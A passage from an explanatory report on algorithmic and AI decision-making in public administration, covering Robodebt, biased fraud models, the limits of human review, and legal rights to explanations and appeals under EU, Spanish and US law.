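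All three systems that demanded money also made people prove their innocence. Under Robodebt, people had to provide evidence of earnings going back to 2010, when many of the employers had presumably closed or lost their records. Dutch parents often didn't know which document was missing. Putting the burden of proof on the accused can make a bad system look good. Suppose a rule wrongly accuses 1,000 people, and 300 of them never answer because they have moved, are ill or don't understand the letter. The agency records 300 successful cases, and an overseer who sees only the money recovered will think the rule works. If the agency had to prove each debt from payslips, those 300 people would owe nothing.

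Simple rules still made mistakes easier to prove once a case reached court, although somebody also needed the power to act on the proof. Lawyers could show with a pocket calculator why averaging was wrong, and the same demonstration worked for every victim. If Joan Pell's agency cut off her benefit because of a neural network's score, her lawyers might need thousands of other people's results to show that anything was wrong.

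### Failures since 2024

The failures of newer systems have mostly come to light through the same sort of people. Reporters at The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, asked New York's MyCity chatbot questions and published its answers in March 2024, showing that it gave illegal advice about tips and other matters. The city left the chatbot online. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, employees told the press about mistakes by an automated claims tool.

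Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An internal analysis found that the model selected people for investigation at significantly different rates depending on age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this in December 2024, after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. No claimant could have discovered the differences from their own case. The department said that a person always made the final decision, but that safeguard depends on how well people review the model's suggestions. The differences in rates are weaker evidence of harm than Robodebt's false debts, because they don't show how many people lost money or waited longer.

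Language models have introduced a different kind of error by inventing sources. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report on the automated system that penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic in Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also included an invented quotation attributed to a judgment about Robodebt. Deloitte disclosed its use of a language model and refunded part of its fee.

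In Britain, West Midlands Police assessed the risk of letting supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv attend a match in Birmingham in November 2025. Its intelligence referred to an earlier match against West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable first told members of parliament that the error came from a web search, then conceded in January 2026 that it came from Microsoft Copilot, an assistant based on a language model. He retired soon afterwards. The police had also given other reasons for keeping the fans out, so the decision might have been the same without the invented match.

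So outsiders still find many of the failures, and first official explanations are still unreliable. One difference is that anyone can check whether a football match or court quotation is real, which is probably why these errors surfaced within months. Outsiders have nothing to look up when a score is biased or a summary leaves out a pharmacist's note, so such failures could last much longer.

Amsterdam is an encouraging exception because the city found the problems itself. It built a machine learning model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and worked hard to make it fair. In a 2023 pilot, the city found that the model was still biased, though against different groups than before, and was no better than caseworkers at finding problems with applications. It abandoned the model and later let journalists examine what had gone wrong. The city had decided in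 advance to measure errors across groups and was willing to stop, which was easier because no payments depended on the model yet.

None of these recent cases involved documented harm on the scale of Robodebt. Governments may have learned from the earlier scandals, or the larger failures may not have come out yet. It took more than four years to stop Robodebt, and a language model that a benefits office adopted in 2025 has been in use for much less time.

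### Does a quiet record mean a safe government?

Niu tested whether failures become less visible as governments put more of their services online. The data cover ten wealthy democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, Niu checked whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, contained at least one incident. Niu measured online government with a United Nations index that runs from 0 to 1, using each country's index from the year before. This left eight usable years per country, or 80 observations.

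The main model compares each country with itself over time and allows for a general trend across the years. Leaving out those adjustments, its central estimate is:

change in the chance of any recorded incident = −1.004 × change in the index

If a country's index rose by 0.1, the database would be about 10 percentage points less likely to list an incident for that country the next year. Among years with incidents, however, the index was almost unrelated to the number of incidents per person.

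The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error, a measure of how much it could vary by chance, is 0.498, about half the size of the estimate. With only ten countries, a standard 95 percent range would run from roughly −2.13 to 0.12, which includes no effect. Niu reports the result as significant only at the looser 10 percent level. A second model's result is significant at the usual 5 percent level, but that model uses 48 observations from six countries because it has to drop countries where the record was the same every year. The UN also publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 annual observations contain less information than 80 separate measurements would.

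The database also includes incidents at private companies, such as accidents with self-driving cars, which have little to do with how a government runs its websites. A link between online services and all AI incidents is therefore only indirect evidence about failures inside government.

Even a precise estimate would leave the main question open. The number of failures on public record depends on two things:

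recorded failures = actual failures × share that become public

If 5 percent of a careless government's 20 failures become public, it has one failure on record, the same as a careful government with two failures, half of which become public. Online services could shorten the record by helping officials prevent mistakes, or by giving people an easy-to-use website where they complain instead of going to a newspaper. Niu accepts that the data cannot separate these explanations, and describes the test as a check on whether the theory is plausible.

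Niu offers Robodebt and the Dutch affair as examples of harm building up while highly digital governments appeared to be running well. The Dutch affair fits fairly well, since parents fought alone for years and many thought the mistake was their own. Robodebt fits only at first, because from late 2016 its problems were reported in the news and raised before tribunals and an ombudsman. It still ran until November 2019 because the ombudsman had misleading information, the tribunals could decide only single cases, and ministers did not want to stop it.

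Political scientists distinguish between "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints, and "police patrol" oversight, in which inspectors look for problems themselves. Counting recorded incidents captures only the problems that people complained about. To learn whether an agency with few complaints is safe, an overseer has to measure failures without relying on complaints, as Michigan did when it reviewed old fraud findings. The random sample of files suggested earlier for Joan's agency would also do this.

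## Does review by a human official catch the errors?

Human review of an automated system's output is reassuring only if the reviewer usually notices when the system is wrong. Agencies often answer criticism of these systems by saying that a person makes the final decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions said this about its fraud model, and a VA official told Congress much the same about disability claims.

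### What the rules ask of the reviewer

An official who reviews a system's output before it takes effect is often called a "human in the loop". In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for such a person and found that their requirements differ considerably.

Twenty of the rules restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the European Union's data protection law does. Someone clicking "approve" would satisfy the literal wording of these rules. Fourteen emphasise the official's discretion to reject the system's advice. Seven go further and call for "meaningful" review. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers need the authority to disagree, some understanding of how the system works, and the habit of weighing all the relevant information. An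 official who glanced at Joan Pell's refusal for ten seconds would satisfy the weakest of these rules, but would have to read her file to satisfy the strictest.

### Green's objection

Green argues that people can't do what these policies expect. London police using live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges do override risk scores, but frequently to detain people the tool would have released, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces the problem without removing it. The job is also badly designed. An agency buys a system because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

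Green also argues that the promise of human review leads people to accept faulty systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, because judges kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be accurate, which a judge's discretion can't ensure. Green says that if officials expect to override a tool often because they distrust it, they should improve it or stop using it. He would require agencies to publish evidence that their form of review works, and to get public approval, before they adopt a system.

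The second argument is stronger because it holds even if reviewers catch some errors, as long as everyone assumes they catch many more. The first depends on experiments whose results are mixed.

### When people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it is right.

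Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, found both in the same group of people. They gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food aid. Thirty-one caseworkers answered alone and got 49 percent right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose these suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong. Caseworkers scored 57 percent with the least accurate chatbots (53 to 73 percent right) and 76 percent with the most accurate (at least 96 percent right).

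A good deal of harm doesn't show in the averages. On questions the unaided group found easy, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds. On hard questions, caseworkers working alone scored 22 percent and those with a chatbot that was always right scored 65 percent, though they would have scored 100 percent by accepting every suggestion. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits and don't decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. In practice they might also use a chatbot less. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of a real chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in the city.

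Doctors made similar mistakes when wrong advice came with a convincing source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, then showed them a language model's answers with citations and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

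In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and the study can't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds, because the doctors themselves judged whether a citation was supportive. The result is still a reason for caution about Caputo's hope that AI will make official records easier to check, because links from a summary to Joan's file may also make a misleading sentence more persuasive.

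The people using a tool may not notice whether it helps. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a language model that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claimants in Colorado and their former employers. The officials who decide these claims rated the tool highly, and its questions were better than those in old case files. But in a randomised trial on past cases, officials who used it worked no better or faster than colleagues without it, though their work may have varied less from one official to the next.

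### When people resist it

Other studies found less deference to machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the American public followed wrong advice from an algorithm in 9.0 percent of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in public-sector decisions. They showed people a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and varied whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. People were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, found the same. However, people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped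 minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits affair, did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

If selective adherence occurs in benefits offices, human review could make a biased system worse. Officials would correct false fraud flags against people they find credible and leave other false flags in place.

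The best evidence from real work comes from Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate. After the county introduced its risk score in August 2016, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reconstructs the correct scores and compares them with staff's decisions.

Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool marked the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override the mark. They overrode 43 percent of the mistaken marks, modestly more than the 34 percent they overrode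 overall. Most of the wrongly marked families were still investigated, although many errors were small and some of these families may have needed an investigation.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human expert, so people who trusted both too much would have shown no automation bias in their test. Gosciak and colleagues compared people who had advice with people who had none.

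A more important difference is what other information the reviewers had. Staff in Allegheny County knew what the caller had said and could open the underlying records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say they don't know whether staff who started later would do as well. Caseworkers in Los Angeles could check the chatbot only against their own knowledge, which was often not enough.

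This suggests that Green is right about what most policies achieve but underestimates human reviewers. Reviewers can catch errors if they have a separate source of facts and enough skill to use it. A rule that only requires a human reviewer provides neither. Relying on a model's summary may be riskiest in complicated cases. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that at a Canadian child welfare agency, language models could not correctly identify the case notes relevant to a family's goals, especially as cases became more complex.

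### Eighty cases and 400 minutes

Even a skilled reviewer with the original documents needs time. Joan's 300-page file is unusually long, so take an office where a full check of an ordinary file takes 40 minutes. Suppose an official there has 80 cases a day and 400 minutes to deal with them:

400 ÷ 40 = 10 full checks a day

If the system gets 2 percent of cases wrong, there are 1.6 errors a day among the 80. An official who picks ten cases at random will find, on average:

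10 × 0.02 = 0.2 errors a day, or one every five days

Over those five days the system makes eight errors, so seven go out with the official's signature. This assumes that a full check never misses an error and that the official signs the other 70 cases each day unread. Checking every case would take eight officials a total of 3,200 minutes a day.

The official could instead spend five minutes on every case. This would find more errors than the random checks if a quick look catches more than one error in eight. If it catches one in five, the official would find 0.32 errors a day (1.6 × 0.2). But the agency can't tell from quick looks how many errors they miss. Ten full checks a day would give it 200 fully checked files in a month of 20 working days, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate.

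Choosing cases well helps more than either. If the official can identify a group in which 10 percent of decisions are wrong, perhaps refusals that involve several medical conditions, ten full checks a day will find about one error. Smaller caseloads should help too. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on who is responsible for automated advice, cites research in which people showed less automation bias when they had less to keep in mind.

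### Who takes the blame

The official signed off on all seven of the missed errors. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the reviewer absorbs the blame and protects the organisation and its technology.

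Green's example is a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", not facial recognition, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Agencies can also take credit for an algorithm's strengths while avoiding blame for its limits. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it just a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits.

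The idea can excuse too much. Niu applies it to a New York lawyer who filed a brief in 2023 citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented, but the lawyer chose the tool and could have looked up each case. The Detroit detective could also have investigated further, so it was reasonable to discipline him, but that doesn't excuse the people above him. Whether a reviewer deserves blame depends on whether they had the time, the documents and the authority to reach a different decision. Joan's official had only five minutes for each file, which was not enough, and the managers who set the caseload should answer for that.

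### Repairs and what they cost

Several proposals deliberately make it harder to approve a draft. For high-stakes decisions, Niu suggests a mandatory delay and a screen that requires the official to ask for more evidence, inspect the sources or write down a reason before approving. Niu has not tested these ideas, and expects that organisations under pressure to work fast will tend to remove such measures unless governments require them through purchasing standards or regulations.

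In the office with 400 minutes a day, the main repairs would cost roughly this much, if officials applied them to all 80 cases:

| Repair | Assumption | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the advice | A full check of each case | 3,200 |
| Forced delay | 2 minutes for each case | 160 |
| Answer a counter-argument | 5 minutes for each case | 400 |
| Planted errors | Two extra files, 5 minutes each | 10 |
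| Published override rates | Software does the counting | Almost none |

Having officials decide before they see the machine's advice has some support. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that make people think before they rely on a machine, including one that asked for their own answer first, and found that these reduced overreliance. The doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues also decided first, but still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support the model. That study had no group that saw the advice straight away, so deciding first may still have helped somewhat. It takes a lot of staff time, because an official can't form a real opinion of Joan's claim without reading her file. An agency could do it for a random sample of claims and use the first answers to measure how often the advice turned a right decision into a wrong one.

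Buçinca and colleagues also tested a forced delay, in which people had to wait for the machine's advice. They found that people tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so busy officials would probably look for ways around them. An official could also spend the delay answering email instead of reading the file. A delay seems most useful for a few serious decisions. If eight of the 80 cases would stop someone's payments, a two-minute pause on each would add only 16 minutes.

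Niu's proposal for required dissent would pair each draft with a critique and record how the official resolved the disagreement. The official deciding Joan's claim would see the draft refusal next to the best case for granting the claim. There is no direct evidence that this works. If a language model writes the critique from the same ten passages as the draft, the critique will also leave out the pharmacist's note. Officials may also learn to ignore critiques if every draft has one, including the many drafts that are correct. A narrow question would probably work better than a general objection, as it did when Arunkumar had a model check explanations of refusals.

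Planting errors is an inexpensive way for an agency to measure how well its reviewers do, which it otherwise cannot do. A manager adds files with known mistakes to the queue and counts how many the official catches. Gosciak and colleagues used the same principle when they planted wrong suggestions. With two planted files a day, an official would see 50 in 25 working days. If the official caught 10 of them, the catch rate would be about 20 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, because an official who notices an impossible birth date may still overlook a missing document. The agency also has to make sure that no planted refusal reaches a real claimant. It is less clear that planting errors improves reviewers' attention.

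Override rates are easy to publish but also easy to misread. Under British and European data protection guidance, a decision may count as fully automated if people hardly ever disagree with the system. But if a system is wrong 2 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer would override it only 2 percent of the time. A reviewer with a higher override rate can make the results worse. Suppose a reviewer of 1,000 such cases catches half of the 20 errors but also wrongly changes 5 percent of the 980 correct decisions. Only 10 of the reviewer's 59 overrides are right, and the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 59.

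An agency should therefore fully check a sample of overrides and publish how many were right, along with the catch rate for planted errors. It should also break down the results by group, because selective adherence could be missed if the average is good. If officials need a supervisor's approval to reject the system's advice but not to accept it, as in Allegheny County's mandatory cases, the override rate may be low only because agreeing is less trouble.

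## Can people and courts obtain reasons and overturn a decision?

When a reviewer misses an error, the person harmed can still challenge the decision. Suppose an agency refuses Joan Pell's disability claim. To challenge the refusal, she has to find out that software was involved, get the reasons, see the evidence, and put her case to someone who is free to disagree with the agency and has the power to change the result.

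An opaque system can make a decision harder to challenge at each stage. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes the US government's No Fly List, which confused people with similar names and caught military veterans and toddlers. The government would not tell travellers whether they were on it, so they had nothing definite to argue against. The paper also describes benefit systems that kept no audit trail, which made it hard to work out why a claim was refused. If Joan does get a hearing, the judge may assume that the computer is right. If the judge sends her claim back for a new decision, the same program may misread the date of her injury again.

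### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises the decision.

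The third exception, for decisions authorised by law, matters most for Joan. It requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect people, whereas the exceptions for contracts and consent come with minimum safeguards, including the right to have a person step in and the right to contest the decision. Joan's parliament could therefore let the agency automate refusals, and much of her protection would depend on how carefully parliament wrote the law.

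The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap, because an agency could put an official at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has final authority on EU law, narrowed the gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but wouldn't disclose the factors or their weights, and said the decision was the lender's. The lender couldn't explain the score either, because it didn't have that information.

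The CJEU (2023) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

If Joan's agency received a fraud score from another body and stopped payment in 97 of every 100 cases with a high score, the score would very probably count as a decision. If it stopped payment in 60 of every 100, this would be much less clear, because the court set no threshold. Joan would also need to know how often officials depart from the score, which usually only the agency knows.

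A Dutch court had already dealt with a system whose output had no immediate legal effect. The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to link data from several public bodies and flag people worth investigating for possible benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model secret, so the judges couldn't check how it worked, and the law didn't require anyone to tell people they had been flagged. The court didn't need to settle whether a flag was an automated decision under Article 22. Civil rights groups and a trade union had brought the case, and the ruling ended the system for everyone, including people who didn't know SyRI had processed their data.

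### An explanation of what was actually done

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what someone can ask for after an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight, but the information it sent suggested she was creditworthy, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

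The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand them. The complexity of the system did not excuse a failure to explain it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that part of the information is a trade secret, it has to give that part to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

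Joan's agency could easily meet this standard with the points score described earlier. It could write, "You scored 4, and we check claims that score 4 or more. With a doctor's letter on file, you would have scored 3." For a neural network, staff could change one fact at a time and rerun the model. The answer might still mislead her, as it did in Arunkumar's test cases, where removing one ground for refusal left another in place. An agency should therefore check that its suggested change would reverse the decision.

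This right applies only if the decision is automated as Article 22 defines it. If an official actually weighs Joan's file with the help of a summary, Joan has to rely on national laws that require officials to give reasons, or on the EU's newer AI Act.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a person bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. It gives the people affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess eligibility for public benefits. A program with a narrow preparatory task, such as copying dates out of medical letters, might not count as high-risk, even though a wrong date could lead to Joan's claim being refused.

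The right's start date is unclear. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that lawmakers moved the obligations for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter. Those sections include the duty to tell people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it may formally have applied since August 2026. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections, and it is hard to see how the right could work without them. Joan probably shouldn't rely on it before December 2027.

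### Source code for a watchdog

An explanation written for Joan would not let anyone check the system as a whole. Spain's Supreme Court addressed this problem in a case about BOSCO, a government program that electricity companies use to check whether customers qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio, a foundation that investigates public bodies, asked for the program's source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council let Civio have the technical specification and the test results but not the code, and two lower courts agreed.

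The Spanish Supreme Court's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (September 2025) ordered the government to hand over the code of a program used to automate decisions. Spanish law requires reasons for both human and automated decisions, and the judges held that the reasons for an automated decision are found in the parameters written into the code. They added that Spain had no independent authority checking such programs, so outsiders had few other ways to find mistakes.

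The Tribunal Supremo gave little weight to the government's argument that the code was its intellectual property, because the state had written BOSCO for a public purpose and wasn't competing in a market. The judges suggested that confidentiality agreements and limits on how people use the code could reduce the risk to that property. The security argument was more serious, since the lower courts had accepted that attackers could use the code to reach sensitive data, such as records of disability or domestic violence. But an official report had said that disclosure makes the weaknesses of any program more severe, and the judges reasoned that if this were enough to justify secrecy, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public system. Disclosure might also let outside experts find weaknesses that officials had missed.

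The government's lawyer also argued that BOSCO was only a tool within an ordinary procedure, so anyone wrongly refused could ask a court to apply the law to their own case. One of the lower courts accepted this. The argument is fair for individual appeals, because a judge doesn't need the code to overturn a refusal if the customer proves that they meet the conditions. But the code could show that the program makes the same mistake for everyone in that customer's position, most of whom will never go to court.

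Civio (2025) called the ruling in its favor a giant step towards transparency, but it was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025.

The ruling is also less useful for systems that learn from data, because their code contains no written conditions to compare with the law. For a neural network, a court order requiring the government to let Civio run test cases would be more useful.

### What American courts ask for

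The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away someone's liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they stop welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. The Court weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government.

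This test can easily cover software. If 20 percent of a program's decisions to stop payments are wrong, a hearing beforehand protects many more people than if 1 percent are wrong. But a claimant needs the error rate to make this argument, and an agency that has never measured it can't supply it.

Some courts have treated a person's inability to check a result as a problem in itself. In 2017 a federal judge refused to throw out a due process claim by teachers in Houston, whose school district had rated them with a company's secret formula. The teachers could not check whether their scores were correct. The district later settled.

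The Administrative Procedure Act separately requires courts to set aside federal agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges look for a rational connection between the facts an agency found and the choice it made. They don't ask whether they would have made the same choice, and they give agencies particular leeway on technical predictions. In 1983, the Supreme Court upheld nuclear regulators' assumption that buried waste would not leak, although this was uncertain.

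### Does existing law already cope?

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks these rules can accommodate machine learning without much change. An official who fines a food company for storing food at the wrong temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. He thinks an agency can justify a model in the same way, by describing its purpose and design and showing that it does at least as well as the old procedure. He adds that judges have never been able to see inside officials' minds. He also argues that because programmers have to define a model's goal precisely, officials may have less room to follow their own preferences. He worries most that automated government will lack human empathy.

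Calo and Citron think automation raises a more basic problem. Congress gives agencies power because the world is too complicated for legislators to manage in detail, and agencies are supposed to have expertise and adapt when circumstances change. An agency that buys a system it doesn't understand gives up both. In the Arkansas home care case, officials admitted in court that they didn't know how their algorithm worked. In Colorado, a benefits system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through the required public consultation. Some had no basis in law, including one that made staff ask applicants whether they were beggars. Calo and Citron would keep both agencies and software, but they want agencies to choose tools that add to their expertise instead of replacing it.

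The two sides are partly describing different agencies. Coglianese has in mind one that tests its system properly, while Calo and Citron draw on lawsuits, which mostly involve agencies that didn't. The lawsuits show that bad practice is common enough to worry about, but not how common it is.

The thermometer comparison works only where a reading can be checked against a true answer. A food company can check its fridge with a second thermometer, but Joan has no second instrument that measures whether she can work. An agency would probably test its model against past decisions by officials, so high agreement might mean only that the model repeats their mistakes. Calo and Citron's argument, however, would be difficult to use in court. American judges generally ask whether Congress gave an agency enough guidance, not whether its staff still have the expertise Congress expected. The argument is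 more useful to legislators deciding whether to give an agency more power.

### Reviewing the model and not its results

*Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, tests Coglianese's position against three hypothetical rules. In the first, financial regulators use a model to spot a risky kind of lending, confirm the pattern in their own records, and regulate that lending. This rule raises no new legal problem because the regulators can defend it without mentioning the model.

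Under the second rule, a model predicts that drugs with a certain combination of features will harm children. The drug regulator can't explain the connection or confirm it from past data, but requires extra tests because the model has done well before. Under the third, which is close to Joan's situation, a model approves disability claims that are very likely to succeed and sends the least promising ones to the back of the queue.

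The note concludes that all three agencies could probably satisfy a court with what it calls second-order evidence, which covers how they designed, trained and tested their models instead of the reasons for each result. But a carefully built model can still produce absurd results. In the note's hypothetical example, the disability model gradually starts to delay only people named Daniel. A human official would realise that something was wrong and know that a manager or judge might ask for an explanation.

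Judges may also be poorly equipped to assess this kind of evidence. In an earlier case about a model of beluga whale numbers, the court could discuss assumptions such as how many belugas killer whales ate. With a neural network, lawyers might argue about which optimisation method the engineers should have used. The usual reasons for deferring to experts are also weaker. A drug regulator, for all its knowledge of drugs, may know little about building models. And if a model only extracts the date of Joan's last medical appointment, there is no scientific uncertainty to justify deference, because anyone can read the letter.

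The note somewhat exaggerates how little a court could learn, since experts can still test a network one fact at a time. Many models also stay fixed until someone updates them, whereas the note tends to assume that they keep learning while in use. Even a fixed model may get worse as the people applying change. The note's main recommendation, which does not depend on either point, is that agencies should publish yearly reports on a model's errors and odd results, and that people should be able to challenge the decision to keep using it. People can already petition an agency to repeal a rule, but courts review a refusal so deferentially that this would probably work only in extreme cases.

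### Reasons written after the event

A language model can write Joan a fluent letter explaining any refusal, but how the letter was produced determines whether it contains the legal reasons for the decision.

| How the letter came about | Are these the reasons for the decision? |
|---|---|
| An official decides, and a model turns the official's notes into a letter | Yes, if the official checks the letter |
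| A model drafts a refusal, and an official reads the file, agrees and signs | Probably, because the official has adopted them |
| A model drafts a refusal, and an official signs it unread | In form, but hardly in substance |
| A score refuses the claim, and a model then writes a letter from the file | Only if the letter reports what drove the score |
| Joan appeals, and the agency asks a model to explain the old refusal | No, though the agency may be able to decide again |

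These answers come from older principles. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's action on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. A lawyer can't defend the decision in court with a justification the agency didn't use, and there is no obvious reason to let a language model supply one either. The words "actually applied" in the CJEU judgment lead to much the same result. The scoring company had described a calculation with equal weights, and the court required it to explain how the real result differed.

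Officials can also invent reasons after making a decision. An official may dislike Joan's manner, refuse her claim, and then find a respectable ground in the file. Courts rarely investigate such private motives. But the official who signs takes responsibility for the stated reason, and a tribunal may be able to question that official about it. When a model writes a letter explaining a score it did not produce, its only information about the decision is what the agency supplies. Young's experiments showed that even when a model explains its own answer, the explanation often leaves out something that changed the answer.

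The agency can also use the repeated runs described earlier to test the reason given in the letter, which nobody could do with a human decision-maker. Suppose a model refuses Joan's claim in 92 of 100 runs, and the letter gives a missing doctor's report as the reason. The agency adds the report and runs the claim another 100 times. If the model now refuses it 15 times, the missing report was an important reason for the refusals. If the model refuses it 91 times, the missing report probably didn't cause them, unless a second ground was enough on its own. The agency can check for that by changing both facts together.

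A court could require this test when someone has good grounds to doubt a letter, but a duty to give reasons does little unless the agency must also keep the records the test requires. If the agency has lost those records, ordering a new decision by someone who reads the file would be fairer than accepting a new explanation of the old decision.

### Errors that appeals don't reveal

Appeals work best when a mistake costs one person a lot and is easy to see. Software can also make small mistakes that affect many people. Suppose software underpays 2,000 people by €15 a month. Each loses €180 a year, and together they lose €360,000. Few would pay a lawyer €2,000 to recover €180, and many wouldn't notice the loss.

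If 5 percent of them appeal, there will be 100 extra cases. Suppose the tribunals normally hear 5,000 appeals a year and allow 1,500 of them, or 30 percent. Even if all 100 new appeals succeed, the rate rises only to 31.4 percent:

1,600 ÷ 5,100 ≈ 0.314

If 20 tribunals share the work, each sees about five of these cases a year, and its judges may well treat them as unrelated mistakes. In Michigan, the problem was clear from appeal results because claimants won nearly all of their cases, but a small fault would barely change those results.

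Some harms are hard to prove even for someone who does sue. Suppose an accurate system would refuse 100 of every 1,000 applicants with spinal injuries, but a fault raises this to 120. Joan is one of the 120. Without more information, the chance that the fault caused her refusal is:

20 ÷ 120 ≈ 17 percent

A court that asks whether the fault more likely than not caused Joan's loss would reject her claim, and would reject the other 119 for the same reason, even though the fault did cause the loss in 20 of the cases. The agency might be able to identify those 20 by rerunning every case without the fault. Joan can't do that, and a judge hearing only her case may see no need to order the agency to do it.

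### Who could bring the case for everyone

A representative could act for the whole group. Class actions allow this in some countries, and they eventually brought refunds and compensation to Robodebt's victims. But lawyers usually need to know about a fault before they can start a class action, and a small fault may stay hidden.

The GDPR lets non-profit organisations complain on people's behalf, and each country decides whether they can do so without being asked. The SyRI case shows that an organisation can achieve a lot when a court will hear it. In BOSCO, the Tribunal Supremo recognised Civio as a watchdog acting for the public, although Spanish law lets anyone request official information without showing a special interest.

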